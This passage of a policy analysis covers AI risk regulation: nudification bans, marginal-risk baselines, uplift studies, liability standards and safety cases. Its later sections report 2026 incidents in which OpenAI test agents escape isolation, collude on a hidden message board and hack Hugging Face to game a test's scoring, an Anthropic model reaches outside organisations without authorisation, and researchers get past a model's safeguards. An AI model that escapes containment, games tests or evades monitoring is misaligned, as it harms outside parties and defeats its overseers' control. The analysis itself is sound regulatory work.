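Gradual harm is difficult for both laws. The Code tells companies to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and serious harm to mental or physical health within fifteen. One death is enough to require a report, which suits gradual harm much better than a threshold of 50. But each report has to give the incident's start and end dates. If a popular chatbot made 0.5% of its 10 million users depressed over two years, 50,000 people would suffer and there might be no incident to report. Regulators would need surveys of users and comparison groups to detect such harm.

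Other governments focus on different harms. Levy and Perl note that Chinese rules classify AI services mainly by their power to shape political discussion. Chinese regulators could therefore consider a model a serious risk when Californian regulators consider it harmless, even if both agree on what it can do.

### Images that are harmful in themselves

"Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. They became a political issue partly because of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. An update to Grok's image-editing tools left a loophole that let users make obscene images of real people, often women and minors, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

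The EU responded with a ban in Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 through three new provisions in the AI Act, which Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* lists. It covers sexual or intimate images made without the subject's consent, and child sexual abuse material. When negotiators agreed on the ban in May, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported that it would apply to anyone who sells a system for making such content, or sells a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. It also applies to "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use such systems. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal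 use, so other laws have to cover a teenager who makes a fake image of a classmate.

When an AI system makes a fake nude image of a real person without their consent, the image itself is the harm. One image of one person is enough, so a regulator does not have to imagine an attacker, estimate a probability or wait for 50 victims. It also does not matter that a skilled person could already have made the image with photo-editing software. Testing is much easier than for biological weapons, because an inspector can upload photographs of volunteers, ask the system to undress them and look at the results.

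A system still can't detect whether the subject consented, but a company can avoid that problem by blocking all nude images of real people. There will be more argument over what counts as "reasonable safety measures". If users make a million attempts and a filter stops 99.9% of them, 1,000 images still get through, and a regulator would have to decide whether the filter was a reasonable measure.

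Legislators could not easily copy this approach for hacking, because defenders need working exploits too. For harms like hacking, a regulator needs to know what difference the model makes as well as what it produces.

### The difference a model makes

Marginal risk is that difference. In its simplest form, it is the chance of harm with the model minus the chance of harm without it:

marginal risk = P(harm with the model) − P(harm without the model)

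If a criminal group has a 2% chance of shutting down a hospital with ordinary tools and a 2.5% chance with the model, a regulator should attribute only the extra half a percentage point to the model. To compare different dangers, the regulator would multiply that increase by the size of the harm.

The main argument for this approach is that a model shouldn't be blamed for providing information people can already find in a library. A chatbot that repeats a textbook's account of how anthrax spreads gives a terrorist nothing new, and banning it would deprive medical students of a useful tool without protecting anybody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, makes a similar point in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It says developers' safety frameworks are most useful for risks where the model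 is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because testers can compare people who have the model with people who don't, and there have been few real catastrophes from which to estimate total risk.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same approach for deciding whether to release a model openly. They report that, under a framework they helped develop, open models that detect software flaws posed little marginal risk, while open models that make intimate images of people without their consent posed a substantial one. These findings date from 2024, two years before Mythos Preview, so the one about software flaws needs to be re-examined. The one about images still holds.

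Most studies of the risk a model adds measure only the success rate of attacks. They can miss a large part of the risk, because a model may also increase the number of people who try. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.2 a year. If a model raises the success rate to 2.5%, the expected number rises to 0.25. If the model also makes the attack look easy enough to attract ten more groups, it rises to 0.5.

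### What uplift studies have found

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early uplift study on biological threats. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

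Narayanan and Kapoor thought the study was better than earlier ones that had not compared the model with the internet. But they objected that it covered only a few hours of searching for information, so it could not show whether a model helps with the practical steps they consider harder.

A more recent trial, run by the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025, tested laboratory work itself. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models for a series of tasks that together resembled the work needed to build a virus from its genetic code. The core series was completed by 5.2% of the people with language models and 6.6% of those without, or about four people against five, which is no evidence of a benefit. However, the group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers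 pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give most novices a virologist's skills, but it leaves smaller effects uncertain because the interval includes both a modest handicap and a more than twofold improvement. A regulator that set its limit at a doubling of the risk could not tell whether these models exceeded it. The leading models have also become much more capable since then, and a new trial would take months, by which time developers would have released newer ones.

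Developers have sometimes chosen caution in such cases. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The companies could do this without agreeing on how much help counts as meaningful, but a law requiring such safeguards would have to define it.

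### Five small steps

A model's marginal risk depends on what "without the model" means. It could mean a world with no modern AI, or a world with every model except the new one. Suppose an attacker starts with a 2% chance of success, and each of five releases raises that chance by a fifth. The fifth release adds less than one percentage point compared with the fourth, but the attacker's chance is now about 5%, two and a half times what it was before the first release.

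| | Chance of success | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the releases | 2.0% | – | – |
| First release | 2.4% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Second release | 2.9% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Third release | 3.5% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Fourth release | 4.1% | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Fifth release | 5.0% | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |

A rule that let each release raise the risk by up to 25% would allow all five, while a rule against more than doubling the original risk would stop the fourth. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may look safe compared with the previous one even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. It also found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

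A company can take advantage of a moving baseline without doing anything dishonest. The essay *Marginal Risk is BS* points out that a developer can split one unacceptable increase in risk into several acceptable ones by releasing models more often. It adds that increases also accumulate across companies. If ten developers each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%. If they did this every month for a year, and the increases compounded, the risk would more than triple.

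A baseline fixed at, say, the tools available in 2023 would avoid this, but it could rule out models that add little danger. Suppose the fifth model in the table is open-weight, so nobody can withdraw it, and a sixth company wants to sell a model with exactly the same abilities. Measured from 2023, the new model is far over the limit, yet banning it would do little for safety because attackers already have the fifth. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a fixed standard could handicap careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, but accepts that a moving standard may lead to "risk creep".

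### When the baseline is a competitor

Some developers have gone further and reserved the right to compare themselves with their rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred directly or indirectly to competitors' models in assessing marginal risk. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones, but only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

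The reasoning is that safeguards on one model do little good if a rival model has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues think this reasoning is harder to apply than it sounds. A company would have to know how capable the rival model is and which safeguards it has, and companies keep much of this secret. It would also have to assume that criminals know about the less protected model and can easily switch to it. A criminal who uses only the best-known chatbot gains a lot when its developer relaxes its filters, even if an obscure model was already more permissive. Two models may also have different strengths, and an attacker can use both.

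The reasoning fails almost completely for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to 1% of its million users harms 10,000 people. A second chatbot with the same fault and another million users harms 10,000 more, regardless of how much harm the first one did.

Meta's framework set a stricter condition, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, a terrorist without access to one could use the other, so neither model would meet the condition. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can truthfully claim that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer, but some courts hold all the owners liable.

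Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. This standard can rise but not fall, whereas a company that follows its least careful rival can only lower its standard. A new train usually replaces an old one, but a new AI model often joins the models that people already use, so even a model no more dangerous than the last can add to the total danger.

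Existing laws contain both kinds of baseline. SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore excuse its model by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. The wording also suggests that a hundred scattered papers would not excuse a model that combines them into one working protocol, a question SB 1047 had left open. One possible loophole is that somebody could publish a chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, which would arguably make it public. In the EU, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) exempts a model from its security commitment if at least one open-weight model is more capable. That baseline moves whenever somebody publishes a better open-weight model. It is reasonable for protection against theft,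 because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

A regulator needs both baselines. Comparing current risk with the risk on a fixed date shows whether the public is in more danger than it used to be, and so whether the government should act, for example by tightening the screening of DNA orders or pressing all developers for stronger safeguards. Comparing a new model's risk with that of the models already available shows whether withholding it would help. A company that reports only the second comparison leaves out the one that would reveal a gradual increase in risk.

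### When defenders gain too

The calculations so far include only the help a model gives attackers. In computer security, the same model also helps defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor note that security experts have generally thought it better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 2% chance per year of a serious attack, or 20 attacks a year on average. A new model raises the chance to 4% for hospitals that do nothing, but cuts it to 1% for those that use the model to find and repair their security flaws. The expected number of attacks rises to 25 if half the hospitals use the model this way, and falls to 16 if four-fifths do. The model reduces expected attacks only if more than two-thirds of the hospitals use it for defence.

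No test of the model could measure that proportion, which depends on hospitals' budgets, staff and habits. Even when the total falls, the hospitals that do nothing face twice their previous risk, and these are likely to be the poorest ones. A regulator who looks only at the total would approve the release, while one who worries about small rural hospitals might approve it only with money for repairs, or after defenders have had early access to the model.

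The laws mostly leave this calculation out. Neither SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk nor the AI Act's definition of systemic risk subtracts the attacks that a model prevents. Williams and colleagues note that Meta considers benefits when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold. Leaving benefits out makes the law easier to apply, and companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate them. But it could also lead a regulator to block a model that would have made most people safer. The omission matters less for biological weapons, where a better vaccine may arrive years after an attack, and hardly at all for nudification apps, which have no defensive use.

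### How much risk to accept

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. The law still leaves them to choose most of those thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their own. Signatories of the EU's Code must define measurable levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and go ahead only if the model stays within the acceptable levels with a margin for error. They may express a risk as a probability and a sum in euros, or just as "moderate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in making companies set these levels beforehand, because they can't then relax them to suit a launch.

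Companies have not used this freedom to be very exact. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Levy and Perl found no major AI framework that states an acceptable risk as a number. They want a public authority to set one, because deciding how often to allow harm to people is a value judgement that engineers have no special right to make. They do not propose a figure for general-purpose models.

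Older industries have such figures. Aviation engineers assess how bad the failure of each function would be and set a limit to match. For flight controls, the limit is one failure in a billion hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. At that rate, 400 reactors would have one such accident about every 25 years. The commission also has a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident, which resembles a limit on marginal risk with a fixed baseline.

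Suppose a government applied the 1-in-10,000 figure to SB 53's definition, as the highest chance per year that each frontier model could have of causing a catastrophe. Ten models at the limit would have a combined chance of about 1 in 1,000 per year, so the government would also need a limit for the whole industry. Checking compliance would be even harder, because by the rule of thumb for runs without a failure, it would take 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the limit holds.

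Aviation engineers calculate the risk of a rare failure from the failure rates of individual parts, instead of waiting a billion hours to see how often it happens. If any of three independent systems can do a job, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. An AI developer may also have three layers of protection, such as trained refusal, a filter and checks on suspicious accounts. But an attacker looks for a request that gets past all of them, so multiplying their failure rates would make the model look far safer than it is.

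Even a demanding limit protects people only from failures that somebody has defined. Levy and Perl write that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under aviation's main standard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software was doing what its designers had specified when it pushed the planes' noses down in response to a faulty sensor.

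A public limit could still be useful before anyone can measure a model's risk that precisely. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 and a company itself reported a risk of 1 in 500, the regulator could object to the release without running any tests. But a company that knew the limit would be tempted to report a lower estimate, and the regulator would then have to ask how the company had arrived at it.

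## Which legal standard applies, and who must prove it

Suppose a company reports that its model has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the regulator suspects the true figure is ten times higher. If neither can show who is right, the result depends on the legal standard, which determines what someone has to prove, and the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is too weak.

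The table compares four standards, from weakest to strictest. The first three come from American tort law and vary somewhat between states. For these, the table uses a hypothetical case in which a criminal has used a model to shut down a hospital and the hospital is suing the developer.

| Standard | What someone must prove | Who must prove it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care (negligence) | The developer owed the hospital a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and so caused the harm | The hospital | After the harm |
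| Defective product | The model was a product with a defect that caused the harm | The hospital, though some courts make the maker justify its design | After the harm |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the harm, however careful the developer was | The hospital | After the harm |
| Approval before sale | The product is safe enough for its intended use | The developer | Before anyone can buy it |

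In most civil lawsuits, proving something means showing that it is more likely than not.

### The price of a precaution

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand gave a definition of reasonable care that lawyers and economists still use. A person should take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

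*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a monitoring system that removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. Removing that chance is worth $50 million, so a reasonable developer would buy the system. If the chance is only 1 in 100,000, removing it is worth $5 million, and a reasonable developer may decide not to buy the system. The break-even point is 1 in 25,000, and nobody can measure a frontier model's risk well enough to know whether it is above or below that.

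A catastrophe would be evidence for the higher of the two probability figures. If a court had thought them equally likely beforehand, it should afterwards think the higher one ten times as likely as the lower. But negligence depends on what the company could have known when it decided against the monitoring system, before this evidence existed.

The value of a precaution also depends on which others the company has taken. A sealed test network might cost $5 million and cut the chance of the same catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, a reduction worth $40 million. A $20 million monitoring system that halves the remaining risk would then be worth only $5 million. Without the sealed network, the same system would be worth $25 million, and a reasonable developer would buy it. A court therefore has to consider the company's other precautions when it judges a missing one.

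Even if the hospital proves that the developer was careless, it must also show that more care would have prevented the harm. Suppose a cheap filter would have stopped 40% of attacks like this one. The developer should clearly have installed it, but it probably would not have stopped this attack, so under the usual rule the hospital gets nothing.

### When nobody in the industry is careful

Courts often avoid such calculations by asking what other companies in the industry do. This works reasonably well for surgeons or bridge builders, who have had a long time to learn from mistakes. Frontier AI has only a few developers, all under similar pressure to release models quickly, and its customs are a few years old. If every developer tests hacking agents in a poorly isolated environment, they are all taking the same risk, and the custom is not evidence that the risk is reasonable.

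Under American law, a court can find a company careless even if it followed common industry practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which Judge Learned Hand found a tugboat owner careless for not having a working radio receiver on board, although most tugs did without one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

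But radios were already on sale in 1932. A court can reject an industry's custom only if someone can identify a better precaution that was available, and in AI one may not exist yet. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can help fill this gap, because a court may use them as evidence of reasonable practice. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They are probably right that it could carry some legal weight, but a careless company could also cite its compliance with a vague standard as evidence of care.

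Legislators could write detailed rules instead of relying on custom, but they would have the same trouble knowing which precautions work. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier systems safe and secure, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. Meanwhile, regulators would closely monitor how companies apply the principles. This assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's precautions than at writing rules for them. That seems right, since it is easier to find a weakness in one test environment than to specify a secure one for every future model. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and they call it urgent for governments to hire more specialists. The approach would work badly until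 that happened.

### Products and explosives

Product liability concerns what was wrong with the product rather than how the developer behaved. In claims about a faulty design, many American courts expect the injured person to describe a reasonable alternative that would have been safer, which would be very hard for an outsider to do with a language model. California's rule is more generous to injured people. If they show that a design caused the injury, they can make the manufacturer prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer could then present evidence of the software flaws its model had helped to repair, a benefit that California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

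In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). American judges have not agreed on when software counts as a product, so cases like this may help settle whether product law applies to chatbots.

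The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The directive compensates only individuals, so an injured patient might claim under it but the hospital could not. By default, a company is not liable if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer whose tests missed a dangerous ability would try that defence.

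The third standard applies to activities such as blasting with explosives. A court generally has to find that the activity is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The company then pays for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. The company, rather than the court, decides whether a $20 million monitoring system is worth buying, using its own estimate of the risk. Because it pays for the harm, it has a good reason to improve that estimate and to ask whether it should carry out the activity at all.

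That reasoning fails when the company cannot pay for the harm. If a developer with $50 billion causes $500 billion of harm, it can lose only the $50 billion. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, its expected loss is $5 million, so a $20 million precaution is not worth it to the developer, even though it would save the public far more. Insurance may not help. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against five AI developers.

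Nuclear power has the same problem. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for an accident to the insurance available to the industry. As Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not make an accident less severe. They would still offer similar caps to AI developers who get certified, which would weaken the incentive to take precautions, much as Ball's scheme would. Another rule in nuclear law, which keeps a plant operator liable for harm by third parties such as saboteurs if its own security was inadequate, seems more useful for AI.

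### Should developers have to prove safety?

A lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe, which is a strong reason to establish beforehand whether a model is safe. The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* objects to the norm of treating a model as safe if outside evaluators look for danger and find none. It proposes that developers provide evidence of safety and that a government body, or one the government has approved, review it. The main reasons it gives are that a catastrophe would do far more harm than a delay, that tests may never detect every danger, and that developers have more money, expertise and access than any evaluator.

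The last reason is the most convincing, because it holds even for people who doubt that AI could destroy humanity. Whoever has the evidence should usually have to produce it. The argument about delay is weaker for a model like Mythos Preview, because holding it back would also have kept the people who could fix thousands of software flaws from finding them.

Moving the burden of proof from the state to the company changes little unless the required level of proof changes too. Suppose a test finds no dangerous ability, and a regulator then puts the chance that the model has it at 17%. If the state has to prove that the model is more likely than not dangerous, the company may release it. If the company has to prove that the model is more likely than not safe, it may still release it, because the chance of safety is 83%. The regulator can block the release only if the company has to meet a standard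 above 83%, such as 95%. Under the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", the burden of proof decides the case only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing.

Supporters of a stricter rule often cite drug regulation. An American drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective for its intended use, and the FDA weighs the benefits against the risks before allowing its sale. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is probably a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and other safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

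A safety case starts with a claim narrow enough for a critic to attack. For example, a company might claim that a planned hacking test will not harm any computer outside its own network. It would break this down into smaller claims:

- The agents have no route from the test environment to the internet.
- Any passwords they find are useless elsewhere.
- If an agent gets out anyway, staff will notice within ten minutes.
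- Staff can then stop every agent at once.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Security experts could try to break out of the environment, and staff could stage an unannounced escape to see how quickly the monitors raise the alarm. The company should also list its assumptions, record any evidence against its claims and revise the case when it changes the model or the network. A reviewer who finds one open connection can then see which claim it refutes and what depends on that claim.

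It is much harder to make the case that a general-purpose model is safe to release, because the model has no single purpose. *Shifting the burden of proof* concedes that nobody can yet say concretely what evidence would be enough. It suggests that one criterion might be a nearly complete understanding of how a model makes its decisions, which no developer has. A law requiring this today would amount to a ban on frontier models. Some supporters would accept a ban, but they should argue for one directly instead of setting a test that developers cannot pass.

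A safety claim is easier to defend if it covers only particular uses. The FDA approves a drug only for particular uses, although American doctors may prescribe it for others. A developer could not list a chatbot's uses in the same way. Safety cases are therefore more promising for an activity with clear boundaries, such as a release to a few vetted companies or a test in a sealed environment.

### Agents that broke out of a test

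In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when hundreds of agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

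METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers. Hugging Face's own investigation concluded that the agents wanted the answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On either account, the agents were trying to do better on a test that OpenAI had given them.

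The direct damage was small for such a large attack. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face said they had not affected any other models, data or software its customers use. The agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its services.

If OpenAI had written the safety case for a hacking test described above, at least two of its claims would have been false. The agents had a way out. OpenAI also says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A drill might have exposed both problems without anyone having to decide how dangerous the models were.

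### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He relies on two older and broader parts of California law rather than asking the court to find that OpenAI's models were defective products or that testing them was abnormally dangerous.

The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its internal policies and continuing its experiments despite evidence that the safeguards were too weak. To win on deception, the state mainly has to compare what OpenAI said with what it did, and it does not need a threshold for dangerous hacking ability.

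The second claim is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. The classic examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. This claim looks harder to prove, because the known attacks hit particular organisations. But the complaint also alleges that a future loss of control could threaten "any product or service that relies on a computer system or internet connection". If the court has to decide how likely that is, it will have to estimate the kind of probability that makes the Hand formula so difficult to use.

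The Hand formula is much more useful for failures that happen repeatedly than for a catastrophe that has never happened, because repeated failures provide some data. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. With dozens of failures on record, nobody has to estimate a 1 in 25,000 chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each escape does $500,000 of damage on average and that a properly sealed environment costs $10 million. If sealing it would prevent 80 escapes, it would avoid $40 million in damage, so a careful company would pay for it.

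The complaint faults OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during experiments. Capability tests often require this, so a court that treated the removal as careless in itself would push companies towards less informative tests. The complaint's better criticism is that OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in an environment that could not contain them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. OpenAI had said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. California's rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove negligence, so that companies are not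 afraid to make them.

The appeal to other labs is an argument from custom, like the one the tugboat's owners lost with. If even careful developers lose control of their agents, OpenAI looks less negligent, but testing such agents looks more like blasting, which is dangerous however carefully people do it. That could support a claim against OpenAI that doesn't depend on negligence, though the claim would still face obstacles, since stolen data is not physical harm.

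The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Still, the allegations illustrate a practical weakness of making the state prove its case, because the company has nearly all the records.

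California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and hand over any profits from those California considers illegal. These remedies could matter more than the fines, which are up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, the two defendants together would owe at most $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, and a million recipients would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant.

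The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law a few days earlier. They argue that these companies know of no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". Their argument comes close to requiring developers to prove safety, but in this lawsuit the plaintiffs have the burden of proof. As private plaintiffs, they must also show that they lost money or property through the practice they challenge, which the attorney general does not have to do.

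### Europe's research exemption

The European Commission began its inquiries with requests for information, which Euronews reported on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concern the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. By early December the Commission was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

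Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The main obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models during a test, so the exemption seems to apply. The exemption is sensible because a laboratory should not need to satisfy product rules every time it tries out an idea.

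There are two main ways around the exemption. One is to argue that the attack counts as "testing in real world conditions", which the exemption excludes, since the target was a real company. This argument seems weak, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to leave the laboratory.

A stronger argument is that the duties for the most advanced models last for a model's whole life. The Commission's guidance treats later versions that a developer builds from a model's initial training run as the same model, whether or not the developer has released them. If the experimental models came from the same run as a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had failed to manage the risks of a model that the Act already covered. If OpenAI had trained them from scratch, that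 argument would fail, even though the attack and the damage were the same.

The AI Office's requests also cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The Commission might find that OpenAI or Anthropic breached its duties in these areas in handling its released models, without deciding whether the exemption covers the escapes. That case would be easier to win, but it would leave unclear which rules apply when a company loses control of an unreleased model.

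### Laws that begin too late

Requiring approval before sale would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was not selling the models. The EU's Product Liability Directive would not have prevented it either, because it applies only to products on the market. The main American computer-crime statute fits poorly because it punishes intentional intrusions, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this one. Negligence and public nuisance law can apply at any stage, but courts usually consider such claims after something has gone wrong.

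A negligence suit by Hugging Face might not deter OpenAI much either. Compensation depends on the harm that occurred, and the agents caused relatively little. If Hugging Face's losses came to $2 million, OpenAI could easily pay them, although the attack revealed a weakness that could have led to far larger losses with a different target. A regulator with legal power over testing can require changes without waiting for greater harm.

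American drug law is a better model here than the usual comparison suggests, because it covers testing as well as sale. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it must send the FDA its safety data and trial plan, then wait 30 days while the FDA decides whether to stop the trial. The company has to show that the trial is acceptable before running it. An equivalent AI law could require a safety case before hacking tests that use capable agents without their usual safeguards.

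Requiring a month's wait before every test would be a mistake. Developers run evaluations constantly, and the delay would give them a reason to run fewer, which would leave everyone knowing less about the models. American laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens have to register with the government and accept inspections, but they don't need separate federal permission for most experiments. Inspectors could similarly approve an AI company's test environment, monitoring and emergency shutdown, then return unannounced to check that they still work. The company would have to prove that its laboratory can contain a dangerous model, which is much easier than proving that the model is safe.

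## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. As Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in public use. The controls lasted 18 days. Officials had no agreed standard for how dangerous a model must be before they withdraw it, and they made the decision in less than a day.

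Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work. Both sides agreed that the underlying model was extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards stopped the public from using that ability.

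### From a phone call to a shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and the government had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Nolan says it is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or because the White House had asked.

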